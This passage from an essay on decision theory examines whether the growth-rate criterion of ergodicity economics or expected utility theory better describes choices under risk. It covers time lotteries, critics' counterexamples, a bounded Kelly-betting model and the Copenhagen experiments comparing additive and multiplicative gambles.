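Berman and Kirstein (2021), in *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries*, found a case in which the decision rule cannot be rewritten as maximising the expected value of any function of wealth. Their lotteries pay a known sum at an unknown time. Suppose one option pays £100 after either one week or three weeks, with equal chances, and another pays £100 after exactly two weeks. If a new round starts as soon as each payment arrives, both options bring in £50 a week in the long run. But the uncertain option's expected rate for a single round is £66.67 a week, the average of £100 and £33.33.

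The two averages differ even though the payments add up, which should make the right transformation a straight line. To make the averages equal, the gain of £100 would have to count as 75. If the possible waits were one week and nine weeks, the long-run rate would be £20 a week and the expected rate £55.56. The same £100 would then have to count as 36, and a function of wealth alone can't give it both values.

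The ranking may still match the expected value of some other quantity. When every option pays the same sum, the option with the shortest average wait has the highest long-run rate. We can therefore rank the options by the expected value of minus the waiting time, which is a fixed function of the payment date. Berman and Kirstein state that growth-optimal choices satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and in this case they do.

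They no longer do so if the sums can differ. Getting £100 after one week is a rate of £100 a week, and getting £150 after two weeks is a rate of £75 a week, so the £100 ranks higher. Suppose each round of either option now has an even chance of yielding nothing after a ten-week wait instead. The £100 option then brings in an average of £50 per 5.5 weeks, or about £9 a week. The £150 option brings in £75 per 6 weeks, or £12.50 a week, and ranks higher. With so much waiting in both options, the extra week matters less than the extra £50. This reversal violates independence without any switch between additive and multiplicative games.

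Berman and Kirstein also went back to earlier experiments. Someone who maximises the expected rate should always prefer the less certain date, while someone who maximises the long-run rate should be indifferent. Standard theories of discounting also predict a preference for the less certain date. In one experiment with 196 students, between 37% and 73% chose the safer date, depending on the question, and the share tended to be higher when the gap between the two rates was wider. These results count against maximising the expected rate, but indifference wouldn't explain why the share tended to rise with the gap.

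### Near-certain ruin and a 99.9% chance of riches

In *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) respond to Peters's claim that expected utility theory tacitly assumes that expected values show what happens over time. They say the theory assumes nothing about time and can apply to a single decision by one person. The weighted average is a way of comparing options, and nobody has to receive it, in this world or a parallel one. In their view, Peters's own theory needs ergodicity and expected utility theory does not.

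They also give an example in which the growth rule seems to lead to a disastrous choice. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds.

| | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| Each round multiplies wealth by | 1/1,000 for certain | 10 with probability 0.9999, otherwise 10^(−200,000) |
| After three rounds | A thousandth of a cent | $10 million with probability 0.9997, otherwise almost certainly nothing |
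| Expected base-10 logarithm of the multiple, per round | −3 | −19 |

A has the higher growth rate, so the growth rule picks certain ruin over an almost certain fortune.

The ranking is correct over a very long run. B's disaster happens about once in 10,000 rounds and undoes twenty times as much growth as all the other rounds produce. But it probably won't happen in three rounds. The example also depends on treating the difference between a thousandth of a cent and far smaller sums as enormous. If we counted everything below a cent as one cent, B would rank well above A. Someone with logarithmic utility would also choose A, so the example counts against that utility function too. But an expected-utility maximiser can use another function, while anyone following the growth rule must use the logarithm for any multiplicative process.

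Peters and Hulme later restated the case against expected utility without discussing this example. They acknowledge that the expected-utility maximiser may come out ahead in any finite simulation, and base their argument on the limit of infinite time. Peters and Adamou likewise claim an advantage for their criterion only after a long enough wait. A defender could say that three rounds are too few for the criterion to apply, but most people also make only a few important financial decisions.

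Doctor and colleagues add that people don't just accumulate wealth until they die. They spend more while raising children, for example, and want to avoid sudden drops in income. Many things people choose between have no growth rate. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* made a related point about someone who can bet $100,000 on ten tosses of the coin but owns far more in assets that can't be bet. Even ten heads would turn the $100,000 into less than $6 million. If the other assets are worth much more than that, the typical result for the betting money alone is no longer a sensible guide.

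Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, keep the logarithm but give the game a fixed length and a floor. If a gambler's wealth falls to the floor, play stops and they keep a smaller sum. With a 55% chance of winning at even money, the Kelly stake is 10% of wealth. In a continuous-time version of the game, Zhang and colleagues prove that the best fixed stake is always lower than Kelly's if the gambler could hit the floor before the game ends. Near the floor it is much lower. An observer who didn't know about the floor would think the gambler unusually cautious. Zhang and colleagues argue that a curved utility function can represent the low stake without identifying its cause, though they don't want to replace expected utility.

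Peters's critics defend expected utility as a way of ranking probability distributions, but they also say that the utility function gives each sum of money its "subjective value". They don't need this phrase to answer the charge about ergodicity, because the function could simply represent choices. Using it invites the reply that the theory relies on psychology where it should describe the person's circumstances.

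### Do people's choices change with the game?

If the growth rule describes real people, the same person's choices should fit a logarithmic utility in a multiplicative game and a linear one in an additive game. A team of neuroscientists in Copenhagen tested this. Before the results came out, Peters, who had no part in designing the study, wrote in *The Copenhagen experiment* that they might show which of the two theories was right.

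David Meder, Oliver Hulme and colleagues reported the results in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. Each participant played both games, starting each with about 1,000 Danish kroner, or $150. They first learned what nine images meant by seeing each one 37 times and watching their wealth rise or fall after it. An image stood for a sum of money in the additive game and for a factor that multiplied their wealth in the multiplicative game. They then made 312 choices between two gambles, each an even chance of two images, without seeing the results. At the end, the experimenters picked ten rounds at random and applied their results to the starting sum. The fitted utility functions came close to what the growth rule predicts for each game.

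Doctor and colleagues, who discussed an early version of the study, object that it tested expected utility round by round, as if participants received the money each time, although they knew they would receive only the final sum. A proper test would require working out the probabilities of final sums for every sequence of 312 choices and applying the utility function to those sums. No participant could do this, partly because they didn't know which gambles were coming. They therefore faced unknown probabilities, which many people dislike. Multiplying is harder than adding, so the multiplicative game would feel more uncertain and make people more cautious, even if their utility function never changed. The experimenters also kept final payments between $0 and about $560, so neither game was purely additive or multiplicative.

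This explanation accounts for greater caution in the multiplicative game, but it doesn't predict that the fitted curve should be near the logarithm. The growth rule predicted both curves in advance. However, it predicts what people should do over an unlimited number of rounds, and only ten counted.

Later work met part of the objection. In *Are risk preferences optimal?*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues planned a randomised trial that would estimate each participant's utility function separately in the two games. *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) then reported an experiment in which every choice had consequences and participants' wealth changed after each one, so intermediate sums were no longer just steps in a hidden calculation. The experiment again gave strong evidence that people take different risks in the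 two games. Peters and Hulme are among the paper's authors, so a replication by sceptics would be valuable. The result is hard to explain with one fixed utility function applied to each round, though other explanations, such as the difficulty of multiplying, could still account for some of the change.

An experiment on time pressure bears on that last possibility. *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity in timed and non-timed respondents* compared people who felt rushed with people who didn't. Rushing made no difference in an additive game, but in a multiplicative game the rushed group was more likely to choose the option with the higher growth rate. This may mean that people have a feel for growth that doesn't depend on calculation. However, in gambles like the coin, the option that grows faster is also the safer one, so people may instead be playing safe when they have to do hard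 sums quickly.
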